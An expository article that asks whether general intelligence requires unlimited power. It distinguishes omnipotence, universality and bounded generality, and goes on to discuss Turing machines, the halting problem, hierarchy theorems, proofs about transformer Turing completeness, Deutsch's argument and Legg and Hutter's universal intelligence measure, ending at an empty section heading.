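# Does general intelligence require omnipotence? General ability, limited resources and practical power

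## What general, universal and unlimited ability mean

General intelligence is the ability to do well at many different kinds of tasks. Psychologists have used the idea to describe people for more than a century, and computer scientists borrowed it for machines under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their introduction to a volume on the foundations of AGI, Wang and Goertzel describe this intelligence as an all-purpose ability that is not confined to a "narrow collection of problems or domains." This description leaves open how wide the collection of problems has to be and how much time, memory, money or help the system may use to solve them.

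People fill these gaps differently, often without noticing, and two common inferences pull in opposite directions:

- It cannot do everything, so it is not general.
- It is general, so it can do almost anything.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence is not general because it has limits. They write that asking an educated person to play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven exposes the hubris of calling it general. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has objected that this confuses general with universal intelligence. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) also argues from limits, but those of the whole species: if there are tasks no human can do, then humans are not equivalent to an AGI.

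The opposite inference appears mostly in slogans. When Hassabis pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010, his plan was to solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else". He repeated this in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, and added that by "everything else" he had meant the big questions in science. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, writes in *The Gentle Singularity* that with abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else". Hassabis limits the claim to science and Altman attaches conditions to it, but these limits are easily lost when people repeat it. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) observe that people often take the power of a superintelligence, a mind far beyond ours, to be practically unbounded, and they dispute this view.

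### Agents, tasks, domains and resources

A clerk multiplies whole numbers with pencil and paper, using the method taught in schools. The clerk is the agent, the thing that acts. An agent can also be an animal, a program or a company. A task is something with a test for success. "Multiply 37 by 48" is a task, and the clerk passes the test by writing down 1,776. The domain is the class of tasks that a claim of ability covers, in this case the multiplication of any two whole numbers of equal length. Resources are whatever the agent uses to perform the task. The clerk mainly uses time and paper, but agents in general may also use memory, energy, data, tools, money and access to places or people.

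The sentence "The clerk can multiply" is still true if the clerk cannot bake bread or multiply two 100-digit numbers in a morning. Baking is outside the domain, and the multiplication would take too long. People usually leave these limits of domain and time unstated, which works well when they are talking about a clerk but rather badly when they are talking about minds in general.

Multiplication also has the advantage that its steps can be counted. If each multiplication of one digit by another counts as a step and the additions at the end are ignored, multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² steps. So 37 × 48 takes 4 steps, two ten-digit numbers take 100, and two hundred-digit numbers take 10,000. At three seconds a step, the last calculation takes a little over eight hours.

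### Three claims about ability

S(a, t, r) means "agent a succeeds at task t with resources r". The sign ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

Unlimited ability, or omnipotence, is success at every task whatever resources are at hand:

∀t ∀r: S(a, t, r)

An agent of this kind would need no paper, time or other resources to multiply the hundred-digit numbers.

Universality is a claim about a class of tasks D. For every task in the class, some finite amount of resources is enough:

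∀t ∈ D ∃r: S(a, t, r)

Bounded generality is success at every task in the domain that needs no more than a given amount r. Writing c(t) for the resources that task t needs:

∀t ∈ D: if c(t) ≤ r, then S(a, t, r)

This last claim is close to the definition used for the measurements in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021). Under that definition, an agent is fully general if it covers all tasks up to some level of difficulty, and difficulty is measured by the resources a task needs.

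The yardstick c(t) has to be independent of the agent under examination. If "needs" meant "needs for this agent", every agent would be perfectly general, because every agent succeeds at whatever it has enough resources to succeed at. For multiplication, the school method can serve as the yardstick, although faster methods exist for very long numbers and choosing one of them would change the count. Resources are written as a single number r only for convenience, since there are several kinds and one can't always replace another, just as a year of free time does not make up for a missing pencil.

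The order of the quantifiers in the universal claim also matters. "∀t ∃r" lets the budget grow with the task, while "∃r ∀t" means that one budget is enough for every task in the class, which is a much stronger claim. If the class is finite and extra resources never hurt, the two claims are equivalent, because the largest budget that any task requires is enough for all of them. If the class is infinite, the first claim can be true when the second is false. For example, any multiplication can be done with a large enough stack of paper, but no single stack is large enough for all of them.

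Bounded generality comes in degrees, since r can be small or large and D narrow or wide. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) likewise denies that general intelligence is something a system simply has or lacks. It accepts that pooling many people, or giving them outside aids, makes them more general, but regards the gain as incremental and still fundamentally different from universality.

### How the claims come apart

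Two more agents help to separate the claims. One is an adder, a second clerk who never learned long multiplication and uses repeated addition instead. For 37 × 48, she writes down 48 thirty-seven times and performs 36 additions. The other is a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display, which gives an exact answer immediately if it can give one at all. The table lists which of the three gets the exact answer on each budget. Each of the adder's additions counts as a single step, which favors her.

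| Task | Steps needed | Budget of 10 | Budget of 1,000 | Budget of 100,000 | As many as it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 × 48 | 4 | clerk, calculator | clerk, adder, calculator | clerk, adder, calculator | clerk, adder, calculator |
| Two ten-digit numbers | 100 | nobody | clerk | clerk | clerk, adder |
| Two hundred-digit numbers | 10,000 | nobody | nobody | clerk | clerk, adder |

An agent with unlimited ability would appear in every cell, and none of the three does. A universal agent would appear in every row of the last column. The clerk and the adder do, and they would also appear in any further row with longer numbers. The calculator does not, because waiting does not lengthen its display. Bounded generality at a budget of 1,000 steps requires an agent to appear in that budget's column in every row that needs 1,000 steps or fewer. The clerk meets this requirement, but the calculator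 and the adder both fail on the ten-digit numbers.

At a budget of 10, the calculator also passes, since its display has room for every product that can be computed within that budget. So it has bounded generality, up to a point, without universality. The adder, by contrast, is universal over the whole domain but not general at any budget, because on every budget there is some task that the school method could finish and she could not. Universality by itself can be of very little use. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers would take her at least about a billion additions, which is more than thirty years of work at one addition per second without a break.

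Before asking whether an agent is universal, one has to decide what counts as part of the agent and what counts as a resource. The calculator only needs a longer display if displays are resources that can be supplied to it, rather than part of the calculator itself. A clerk with a fixed lifetime supply of paper is in the same position as the calculator. The theory of universal computers roughly assumes a clerk with an endless supply.

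A failure counts against bounded generality only if the task belongs to the domain and can be done within the budget. The clerk is absent from three cells but is still general at all three budgets, because each of those cells requires more steps than the budget allows. These failures show only that the clerk's ability is not unlimited. An empty cell therefore does not by itself justify the inference "It cannot do everything, so it is not general."

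Failures of that sort do exist. *Human ≠ AGI* mentions one from the travelling salesman problem, the puzzle of finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns. When the goal is the longest trip instead, human performance drops severely, below that of one of the simplest rules of thumb, which is to go next to the farthest town. Following that rule takes very little computation. This is a real gap in human generality over any domain that includes such puzzles, and it is a much better argument that humans are not fully general than the fact that few people can compose like Beethoven.

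A definition can also make the inference valid. *Human ≠ AGI* reserves the term AGI for intelligence that is general over all learnable domains, so a single learnable task that no human could ever master is enough to show that human intelligence is not AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues are similarly strict. They hold that a definition that picks out a subset of tasks "can not truly be said to be general", and argue that semantics matter when a field is defining its goal. They may be right, but reserving the word for universality shows only that humans lack universality. It leaves open how general humans are within given resource limits.

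Others reject the requirement. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, already have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they require neither perfection nor universal mastery, since no individual can do every cognitive task. One can doubt their conclusion about the models and still accept their point about the standard, because a test that every person fails does not measure general intelligence.

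"It is general, so it can do almost anything" makes the reverse mistake. It takes a success in one cell of the table, often in the last column, and extends it to all the others. This replaces "there is an r" with "for every r", or widens D to include every task. The clerk can multiply any two numbers, but can't finish a ten-digit product in ten steps and can't produce bread at all. Altman's sentence avoids the mistake by listing energy and governance as separate ingredients. Hassabis's gloss avoids it too, because the big questions in science, though vast, form a domain that doesn't include every task. A definition of generality can't settle whether a broadly competent system could get the resources that a universal claim takes for granted.

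Even omnipotence has limits on most accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* distinguishes the power to bring about any state of affairs, even an impossible one, from maximal power, which no being could exceed. Descartes seems to have held the first, absolute conception. Aquinas and Maimonides thought it incoherent. If an agent could bring about a shapeless cube, an impossible state of affairs would be possible. Most later discussion works with maximal power, so "every task" in the unlimited claim is best read as every logically possible task, which excludes naming the largest whole number. An agent can also succeed at infinitely many tasks without being omnipotent. In the encyclopedia's example, an agent can move a feather into infinitely many positions but cannot move a boulder. The clerk is in much the same position, able to do infinitely many multiplications but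 not to produce a loaf.

### The g factor, the human level and learning

The g factor of psychology is one of three related ideas that get confused with generality. Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on some mental tests usually did well on others, and g is the statistical factor that accounts for this pattern. Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence* names it as the inspiration for the concept of AGI. But g describes a population of test-takers, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out, and does not measure how general any one of them is.

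General intelligence is also distinct from human-level intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil described narrow AI as working "at human levels or better" on particular functions, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* takes this to show that a system is narrow because of its range of functions, not its level of performance. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues imagine an assistant that can do a wide range of things, all of them simple, which would make it general but far less capable than any adult.

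Definitions of general intelligence also differ on whether ability means doing a task now or being able to learn it. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, equates general intelligence with "the ability to learn anything", whereas other definitions are based on what a system can already do. The adder cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers this afternoon, but she could after a week learning the school method from a textbook. A claim that a system can learn a task is therefore a claim that it can do the task once training time and data are added to its budget. Two people who disagree about whether a system "can" do something may have different budgets in mind.

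In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) defines a generally intelligent system as one that can learn new skills in any domain and use them, "given sufficient time and information". The definition does not specify how much is sufficient, but it assumes that for every task, some finite amount r of time and information is enough.

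## What a universal computer can do, and whether brains and language models are one

Computer science has had an exact model of a universal agent since before the electronic computer. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) described a machine that imitates a clerk with pencil and paper. He used it to define which numbers a person could calculate by following rules.

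### The machine and its tape

A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. A head rests on one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step, the machine writes or erases a symbol, moves one square left or right, and enters a new state. Its program is a finite table that specifies these actions for each combination of current state and what is in the square under the head.

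Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 in turn, forever:

| State | Symbol under the head | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | move right | 3 |
| 3 | blank | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | blank | move right | 1 |

Every second square stays blank, because Turing kept those squares free for rough notes.

A machine that adds 1 to a binary number starts at the rightmost digit on its tape. If it reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes a 1 and stops. So 1011 (eleven) becomes 1100 (twelve) in three steps. These two rules work for numbers of any length, because the tape holds the number and the program deals with only one digit at a time.

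Turing justified the design by considering how a clerk calculates by hand. He assumed that the clerk can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance, and has only finitely many states of mind that matter to the work. For example, nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. One has to compare them digit by digit, as a machine would. Turing admitted that such arguments are in the end "appeals to intuition". But the logician Alonzo Church had just defined calculability in a very different way, and the two definitions turned out to be equivalent, which gave Turing's further support.

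### One machine that runs every program

Each of these machines can do only one job. Turing showed that a single machine can do any of their jobs if it has a written description of the machine to imitate.

He first turned the table into text. He wrote each state as D followed by some number of A's, and each symbol as D followed by some number of C's. The first row of the table above becomes DADDCRDAA: in state 1 (DA), on a blank (D), print 0 (DC), move right (R), enter state 2 (DAA). Replacing the letters with digits turns the whole program into one long number, which for this machine begins 3133253117.

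The universal machine starts with such a text on its tape. After the text it writes a series of snapshots of the machine it is imitating. Each snapshot records that machine's tape, its state and the position of its head. To produce the next snapshot, the universal machine

1. finds the state and the scanned symbol in the latest snapshot,
2. searches the text for the instruction that begins with that pair,
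3. prints the digit, if the instruction prints one,
4. copies the snapshot to the end of the tape, with the changes that the instruction calls for.

A universal Turing machine keeps the same table of rules whichever Turing machine it imitates. An ordinary computer works on the same principle, so it can run a new program without being rewired. A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given enough time and memory.

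This is universality in the sense of ∀t ∈ D ∃r, meaning that for every computation, some finite amount of tape and some finite number of steps will do. Someone still has to supply the program, and finding a program is a different problem from running one. There is also no upper limit on how much tape or how many steps a computation may need.

### What no program can decide

A universal computer cannot do some well-defined tasks. For example, no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop with an answer or run forever.

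Suppose a program H could correctly predict whether any program halts on a given input. We could then use H to write a program D that takes the text of any program p and checks whether p would halt when given its own text. If p would halt, D loops forever, and if p would run forever, D halts. When D is given its own text, it therefore halts if H predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever if H predicts that it will halt. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

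Turing's own proof was about machines that print digits forever, like the one in the table. He supposed that some machine could pick these out from the others. From it he built a machine that goes through every program in order and copies one digit from each program that never stops printing. When this machine reaches its own program, the digit it has to copy is the one it is about to write, so it never gets any further.

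It is often easy to tell whether a particular program halts. If it does, running it for long enough will show that, and many programs that never halt can be proved not to. Turing thought that, as far as anyone knew, any given number of the answers could be worked out. But he ruled out a uniform procedure for all of them, so that sooner or later "an essentially new method is necessary". The same limit applies to a person calculating by following rules, since by Turing's analysis a machine could follow the same rules.

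### More time and memory solve more problems

Within the class of computable tasks, the budget matters a great deal. The time and space hierarchy theorems, which go back to work by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in the 1960s, make this exact. Let n be the length of the input. TIME[f(n)] is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in a number of steps proportional to f(n), and SPACE[f(n)] is the same for squares of tape. For all ordinary functions f and g,

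TIME[f(n)] ⊊ TIME[g(n)] whenever f(n) log f(n) / g(n) → 0

SPACE[f(n)] ⊊ SPACE[g(n)] whenever f(n) / g(n) → 0

The sign ⊊ means the class on the right contains everything in the class on the left and something more. So there are problems that some program can solve in about n³ steps but no program can solve in about n² steps.

The proof adds a time limit to the halting argument. A program takes the text of any program p, runs p on that text for about g(n) steps, and then gives the opposite of p's answer. Every program that finishes within f(n) steps therefore disagrees with it on at least one input, so none of them solves the same problem. The time theorem includes a logarithm because simulating p takes extra steps.

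Such a proof produces artificial problems, but the time hierarchy theorem also has consequences for natural ones. One example is chess on boards of any size, without the rule that ends long games in a draw. The number of steps needed to decide who wins from a given position grows exponentially with the size of the board, and the proof of this relies on the theorem.

The theorems are about rates of growth, so they don't apply to a single finite question, which a program could always answer from a stored list. They also don't distinguish between two computers when one is a thousand times faster than the other, because a constant factor doesn't change the rate of growth.

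### Every physical computer is a finite machine

A real computer has a fixed amount of memory. A device with 3 bits of memory, counting the bits that record its place in the program, can be in at most 2³ = 8 configurations, from 000 to 111. A device with n bits has at most 2ⁿ.

If the 3-bit device runs without input for eight steps and hasn't stopped, it must have returned to an earlier configuration, and it will repeat itself forever. So we can solve the halting problem for this device by running it for eight steps and checking whether it has stopped. The same method works in principle for every physical computer, but most have too many configurations for it to be practical. A device with 90 bits has about 10²⁷ configurations, and it could not have gone through them all even at a billion steps per second since the Big Bang. For one gigabyte of memory, the number of configurations is about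 2.4 billion digits long.

A finite memory also puts some simple tasks out of reach. Suppose the 3-bit device reads a string of four binary digits once from left to right, then reads a second string, and has to report whether the two are the same. There are 16 first strings and only 8 configurations, so at least two strings, u and v, leave the device in the same configuration. If the second string is u, the device gives the same answer whether the first was u or v, so it is wrong in one of the two cases. A fourth bit of memory removes this obstacle for four-digit strings, but the same argument then applies to five-digit strings.

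Strictly speaking, then, no Turing machine has ever existed. Some people instead call brains and AI models "approximate Turing machines". A finite system deserves that name if it can work on longer inputs when it gets more memory and time, without anyone redesigning the rest of it. A laptop and the pocket calculator of the previous section are both finite machines, but if someone installs more memory in the laptop, the same programs work on longer inputs. Extra chips would do nothing for the calculator, because it was not built to use more memory.

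### Brains, with and without paper

By this test, a brain on its own does rather badly. Most people who know the school method can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. They have the program but run out of memory, and there is no way to add more memory to a brain.

Paper changes this because, in Turing's account, the clerk can always write more symbols on it instead of relying on a complicated state of mind. Turing modeled the finite part of his machine on the clerk's mind because "the human memory is necessarily limited". He also imagined a clerk who does only one step at a sitting and, before leaving, writes a note explaining how to go on. The note and the symbols on the paper together contain everything that matters about the calculation, so a different clerk could carry out each step.

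Anyone who can follow a table of simple rules can imitate any Turing machine by hand, so a person with paper is universal in the same sense as a universal Turing machine. The paper serves as memory, and the person supplies a small, finite program that can use however much paper is available. Other animals cannot use paper to compute in this way.

People who compute by hand are slow, though. Someone who lived for 80 years and did one step every second, without sleeping, would complete about 2.5 billion steps, which an ordinary processor does in roughly a second. People also make mistakes. If a clerk slips once in 10,000 steps on average, a 10,000-step multiplication of two 100-digit numbers will be free of slips only about 37 percent of the time. Checking the work helps but takes more steps.

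None of this establishes that a brain is only a finite program. Turing's analysis covers what people do when they calculate by rule, and does not address whether they ever do anything else.

### What transformers can compute

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces the next one. The system then adds this token to the sequence and runs the network again. The tokens a model writes before its answer, called its chain of thought, can serve as working notes. The context window is the number of tokens the network can read at once.

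A language model's window can also hold only a finite number of texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million tokens, the maximum is about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. If the system keeps nothing outside the window and always picks the most likely next token, a long enough run must return to an earlier text and then repeat. Any proof that transformers are Turing complete must therefore let some resource grow without limit, and which resource this is differs between the published proofs.

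Li and Wang (2025) proved in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* that for any Turing machine, there is a transformer with a fixed number of weights, each stored to a fixed precision, that can imitate the machine on inputs of any length if its context window is long enough. If that machine is universal, a single set of weights can run any program the user puts in the prompt.

The construction treats the window as a queue. The logician Emil Post had described a machine that reads and removes a symbol at the front of a queue and adds one at the back. It can imitate a Turing machine by storing the tape in the queue and cycling through it. In the transformer, each token stands for a tape symbol and a state. At each step the attention mechanism, the part of the network that looks up earlier tokens, fetches the symbol from the oldest token in the window and the state from the newest.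 A small network then looks up the rule for that pair and writes the next token, and the oldest token drops out. One layer with one attention head is enough. The simulation is slow because one step of the Turing machine can require a full trip around the queue, so a computation of t steps on s squares of tape takes on the order of t × s tokens.

Li and Wang also worked out exactly how long the window has to be. If WINDOW[s(n)] is the class of yes-or-no problems that a transformer of fixed size can solve with a window proportional to s(n), then for every non-decreasing s(n) ≥ n,

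WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)]

The window has to match the memory a problem needs, which can be far less than the number of steps it takes. Suppose some unknown setting of 50 switches opens a lock. Trying every setting takes about 10¹⁵ attempts, but the memory only needs room for the current attempt and for checking it. The equation and the space hierarchy theorem together imply that windows that grow like n² can solve some problems that windows that grow like n cannot, whatever the weights.

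A model can use a shorter context window if it stores some of its memory elsewhere. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, run the same layers L times for each token, which shortens both the window and the chain of thought by a factor of L. The total memory does not shrink, because the network's internal cache must still hold every square of the tape.

In Li and Wang's construction, someone who changes the window length must also reset the positional encoding, a set of numbers that mark how far back each token is. The network uses these numbers to find the oldest token. A simple formula gives the numbers for each window length, and the weights stay the same.

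### A proof that a single transformer fails

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, reached what looks like the opposite result. They fixed the whole network, including its precision and positional encoding, and let only the text grow. They proved that even when the network can read all of the text, it cannot do arithmetic on expressions of every length.

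The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … + 1 shows why. The positional encoding in their transformers works like a set of clock hands that turn by a fixed angle with each token. With a fixed number of decimal places, the hands have only finitely many positions, so their pattern repeats after some number of tokens, C.

The attention mechanism has a similar problem. It gives each token a score and divides by the sum of all the scores, which has an upper limit. Once the text contains very many copies of "+ 1", either the scores of the extra copies round to zero, or the sum overflows and every token's share becomes zero. In both cases, more copies make no difference. Qiao and colleagues proved layer by layer that beyond a certain length, the network ends up in exactly the same state after k copies as after k − C copies, so it gives the same answer to both addition problems and gets at least one of them wrong.

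A higher fixed precision only postpones the failure, and unlimited precision leaves a different problem. Qiao and colleagues proved that when one token other than the last changes in a text of n tokens, the output of a network with L layers changes by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n. This bound shrinks toward zero as the text grows, so on long inputs the network cannot keep any fixed margin of confidence between a right answer and a wrong one.

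*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2026) proves Turing-completeness without such a margin for networks that use softmax, the standard way of computing attention. However, according to Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, the precision in that construction grows in proportion to the computation's running time, and the number of tokens grows exponentially.

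Qiao and colleagues then added a memory. Their agent consists of two transformers, a text store and a few simple tools. One transformer determines whether to continue. A tool fetches the few symbols around the current position in the store, the other transformer computes the next step from them, and another tool writes the result back. Each cycle carries out one step of a Turing machine, and the store can grow without limit. They proved that for every Turing machine there is an agent of this kind that gives the same outputs, using transformers of finite precision and the same tools for every machine. The transformer that computes each step only receives a short input, which avoids the failure with long sums.

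### What each proof holds fixed

Both results are correct because they are about different systems. Li and Wang's transformer gets a longer window and a new positional encoding whenever the problem needs more memory. The single transformer of Qiao and colleagues keeps the positional encoding it started with.

Whether Li and Wang proved that a transformer is Turing complete depends partly on what counts as the same transformer. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that Li and Wang did not prove it. They consider a model with a longer context window a different model, so in their view the proof covers a family of models, one for each window length. They take Turing completeness to require one fixed system that accepts inputs of every length.

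As with the calculator's display, the proof establishes universality only if the window counts as a resource that someone can supply, rather than as part of the model. Cui and colleagues seem right about models as companies deploy them, since those models have windows of fixed length. The operator also has to choose the window length before the run, and no program can work out in general how much memory another program will use, because a program that could would also solve the halting problem. The operator could start over with a window twice as long whenever one proves too short, but a Turing machine doesn't need an operator to do this.

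Cui and colleagues also asked what a fixed model can compute with different ways of handling text that does not fit in the window:

- If the system replaces old text with a summary, as coding assistants do when a session gets long, the whole system is a finite machine. Like the 3-bit device, it can't check whether two strings of any length are the same. It can't check binary additions of any length either.
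- If the input waits in a queue, and for every token the model adds at the back one drops out at the front, the system can do whatever a Turing machine can do with memory proportional to the input. A window of two tokens is enough.
- If the model can read from and write to an outside memory, the system is Turing complete. The same is true of the queue if the model may add two tokens for each one that drops out, because the queue can then grow.

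Brösamle and Eckstein let the network itself grow, though very slowly. The number of layers and their width increase with the logarithm of the length of the longest computation the network must handle, while the numerical precision stays almost constant. They estimate that a common 16-bit number format would be precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

| Proof | Stays fixed | Grows with the task | What the system can compute |
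|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Wang | weights, precision | window, with its positional encoding | anything computable |
| Qiao and colleagues, one transformer | weights, precision, positional encoding | only the text | not even all sums |
| Qiao and colleagues, agent | weights, precision, tools | outside memory | anything computable |
| Cui and colleagues, summaries | weights, precision, window | only the input | what a finite machine can |
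| Cui and colleagues, queue | weights, precision, window | a queue as long as the input | what fits in memory proportional to the input |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | precision, nearly | layers and width, slowly | anything computable within a set time |

Transformers are in much the same position as people. A fixed model on its own is a finite machine, but with a memory that it can read, write and extend, it approximates a Turing machine for practical purposes.

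Turing completeness doesn't distinguish a good language model from a bad one. Cui and colleagues point out that any system that can run Python programs is Turing complete, however bad its language model is. They argue that how a system handles context matters more to its computational power than the transformer does.

### From what a model could compute to what it does compute

All of these proofs use weights that someone chose by hand for a particular task, and training may never find such weights. Brösamle and Eckstein say their results guarantee nothing about learning, but they tested the connection in one case by training small transformers to solve Sudokus with a standard search method. Models that kept the context short by summarizing their work as they went reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept the whole chain of thought failed beyond a certain length.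 Larger models did better on long contexts, but going from 16-bit to 32-bit precision made almost no difference.

Qiao and colleagues wrote 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operators, 100 for each of 13 lengths, and gave them to three existing language models, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM4.5-air. In one condition, the model got the whole expression and had to answer in a single response, in which it could reason in text. In the other, the same model worked as an agent. In each round, it chose an operator, a tool fetched that operator and the two numbers beside it, the model calculated the result in a fresh call, and another tool wrote the result back into the expression. The tools did no arithmetic and gave no hints. For 15/5 + 19/3, the expression in memory became 3 + 19/3 after the first round and 28/3 after the third.

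At 30 operators the agent was more accurate than the single response by 23 percentage points for Llama, 18 for Qwen and 35 for GLM. On short expressions it sometimes did no better or even worse, since a slip in any of its many calls spoils the answer. The totals for GLM over all 1,300 expressions were as follows:

| | Single response | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.92% | 83.38% |
| Mathematical errors | 341 | 126 |
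| Cut-off or badly formatted output | 11 | 90 |

This is decent evidence that working in small steps with an outside memory helps these models with long calculations. It is weak evidence for the theorems, because an expression with 30 operators fits easily into any of the models' windows, so none of them was near the lengths at which the proof predicts failure. The two conditions also had very different token limits. A single response could contain at most 1,024 tokens, whereas the agent could make two calls of up to 512 tokens for each operator, or more than 30,000 tokens for the longest expressions. Only 11 of GLM's single responses failed because they were cut off or badly formatted, so reaching the limit can't directly explain most of its errors. But with a higher limit, a model might have written out more of its steps.

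Of the agent's 126 mathematical errors, 60 came from choosing the operators in the wrong order and 66 from getting a small calculation wrong. The agent in the proof makes no such mistakes, but a real model with a large memory, like the clerk, is universal only as far as its error rate allows. The models tested were fairly small by the standards of late 2026.

### Deutsch's argument that minds differ only in speed and memory

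David Deutsch, a physicist and a founder of the theory of quantum computing, draws a much broader conclusion from universality, that people are "universal explainers" who can in principle understand anything that can be understood. In his view, minds of this kind differ only in speed and memory. A superintelligence might think faster and remember more than we do, but it could not understand any explanation that was in principle beyond us.

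*Why no AGI?*, a post on the blog Conscious Entities, discusses an essay by Deutsch. He argues that because computers are universal, a machine that thinks like a person must be possible, although he believes that giving programs creative thought will take a philosophical breakthrough. The blogger agrees that such machines look possible but doubts that computers are universal, because following a rule requires first recognizing the things the rule is about. If recognition needed rules too, those rules would require further recognition, and so on without end. On this argument, recognition can't be a matter of rules, so no program could do it. One commenter replied that the regress can stop at something hardwired in the brain. That seems right, and neural networks that recognize faces and objects now run on ordinary computers.

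The hierarchy theorems show that which problems an agent can solve depends on how much time and memory it has. Saying that universal minds differ "only" in speed and memory therefore understates the difference, because they also differ in what they can do with those resources. The theorems don't contradict the claim that all universal minds have the same range in principle, because that claim allows each mind as much time and memory as it needs. The halting problem doesn't contradict that claim either, since no computing mind can solve it.

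Deutsch has a fair reply to this. The theorems compare rates of growth, and a mind a thousand times faster than ours has only a constant advantage. How much that helps depends on the problem. If a problem of size n takes n² steps, the faster mind can handle problems about 32 times as large in the same time. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the faster mind can increase n by only about ten, so for some of the hardest problems, being faster doesn't make a mind much better.

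But people have finite lives, so the constant matters to them. An explanation that would take someone a million years to work through is within that person's reach only in the mathematical sense. Paper and computers can add speed and memory, but they may not add understanding. Turing's clerks, who each do one step and leave a note for the next, could complete any calculation without any of them knowing what it was for. The argument from universality shows that the steps can be completed. Deutsch also needs the claim that a person who can carry out every step of an explanation can come to understand it, which the theory of computation does not address.

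Method also matters, because a universal machine can run any program but doesn't automatically have a good one. The adder in the previous section fell far behind the clerk because of her method, not her speed or her supply of paper. Deutsch could answer that she can learn the school method, which is true if someone has already discovered it and she has the time.

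## Universal intelligence as a measure over all computable environments

A universal computer still needs someone to give it a program. For much of what people call intelligence, the hard part is working out from experience which program to run. Suppose a machine has to continue the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Any universal machine can do this if it is given the program "print 0 and 1 in turn, forever", but a learner gets only the digits and has to find a program that produces them.

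No program can learn to predict every sequence that programs can produce. Legg (2006) gives a short proof in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*. For any program p that predicts the next binary digit from the digits so far, there is a program q that prints a sequence p gets entirely wrong. At each step, q runs p on the digits printed so far and prints the opposite of p's prediction. If p guesses at random, q can print whichever digit p is less likely to guess, and p then does no better than a coin toss.

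The proof allows p unlimited time, memory and data, so no amount of resources removes this limit. Some learners still do much better than others over a wide range of problems. Legg and Hutter (2007) turned this difference into a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence*.

### The measure, term by term

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. Since the environment determines what earns a reward, the goal can be anything from winning at chess to finding the way out of a maze.

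The value V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter require that this total never exceed 1. In a version of their coin game, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. A correct guess in round k earns a reward of 2^(−k). If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head has a value of 0.5. If both coins have heads on both sides, the same agent has a value of 0. An agent that switches to guessing two heads after one mistake then earns 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 0.5, while one that switches after three mistakes earns only 1/8. The value therefore depends on how quickly an agent learns.

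The measure covers every environment whose probabilities a program can compute. These environments can involve chance. For example, a program can compute that each side of a fair coin has a probability of one half, even though no program can predict how the coin will land.

There are infinitely many of these environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string of digits is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short loop prints it. Most long random strings have no description much shorter than themselves. The complexity of an environment is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that describes it. These lengths depend on the universal machine that runs the programs, called the reference machine. But switching to another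 machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two.

The universal intelligence of agent π is its expected reward in every environment, weighted by 2^(−K) and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Each additional bit of K halves an environment's weight. An environment with K = 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, or about one in a thousand. With K = 30, the weight is 1/1,073,741,824, or about one in a billion.

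Legg and Hutter justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and the weights likewise give higher scores to agents that prefer simple explanations. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to the measure, because the theorem assumes that all problems count equally.

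Universal intelligence weights environments by their complexity, whereas other measures of generality use the difficulty of the task. An environment can be complex without being difficult. If a complex environment gives the full reward whatever the agent does, even an agent that does nothing gets the maximum.

### Deep Blue and the table learner

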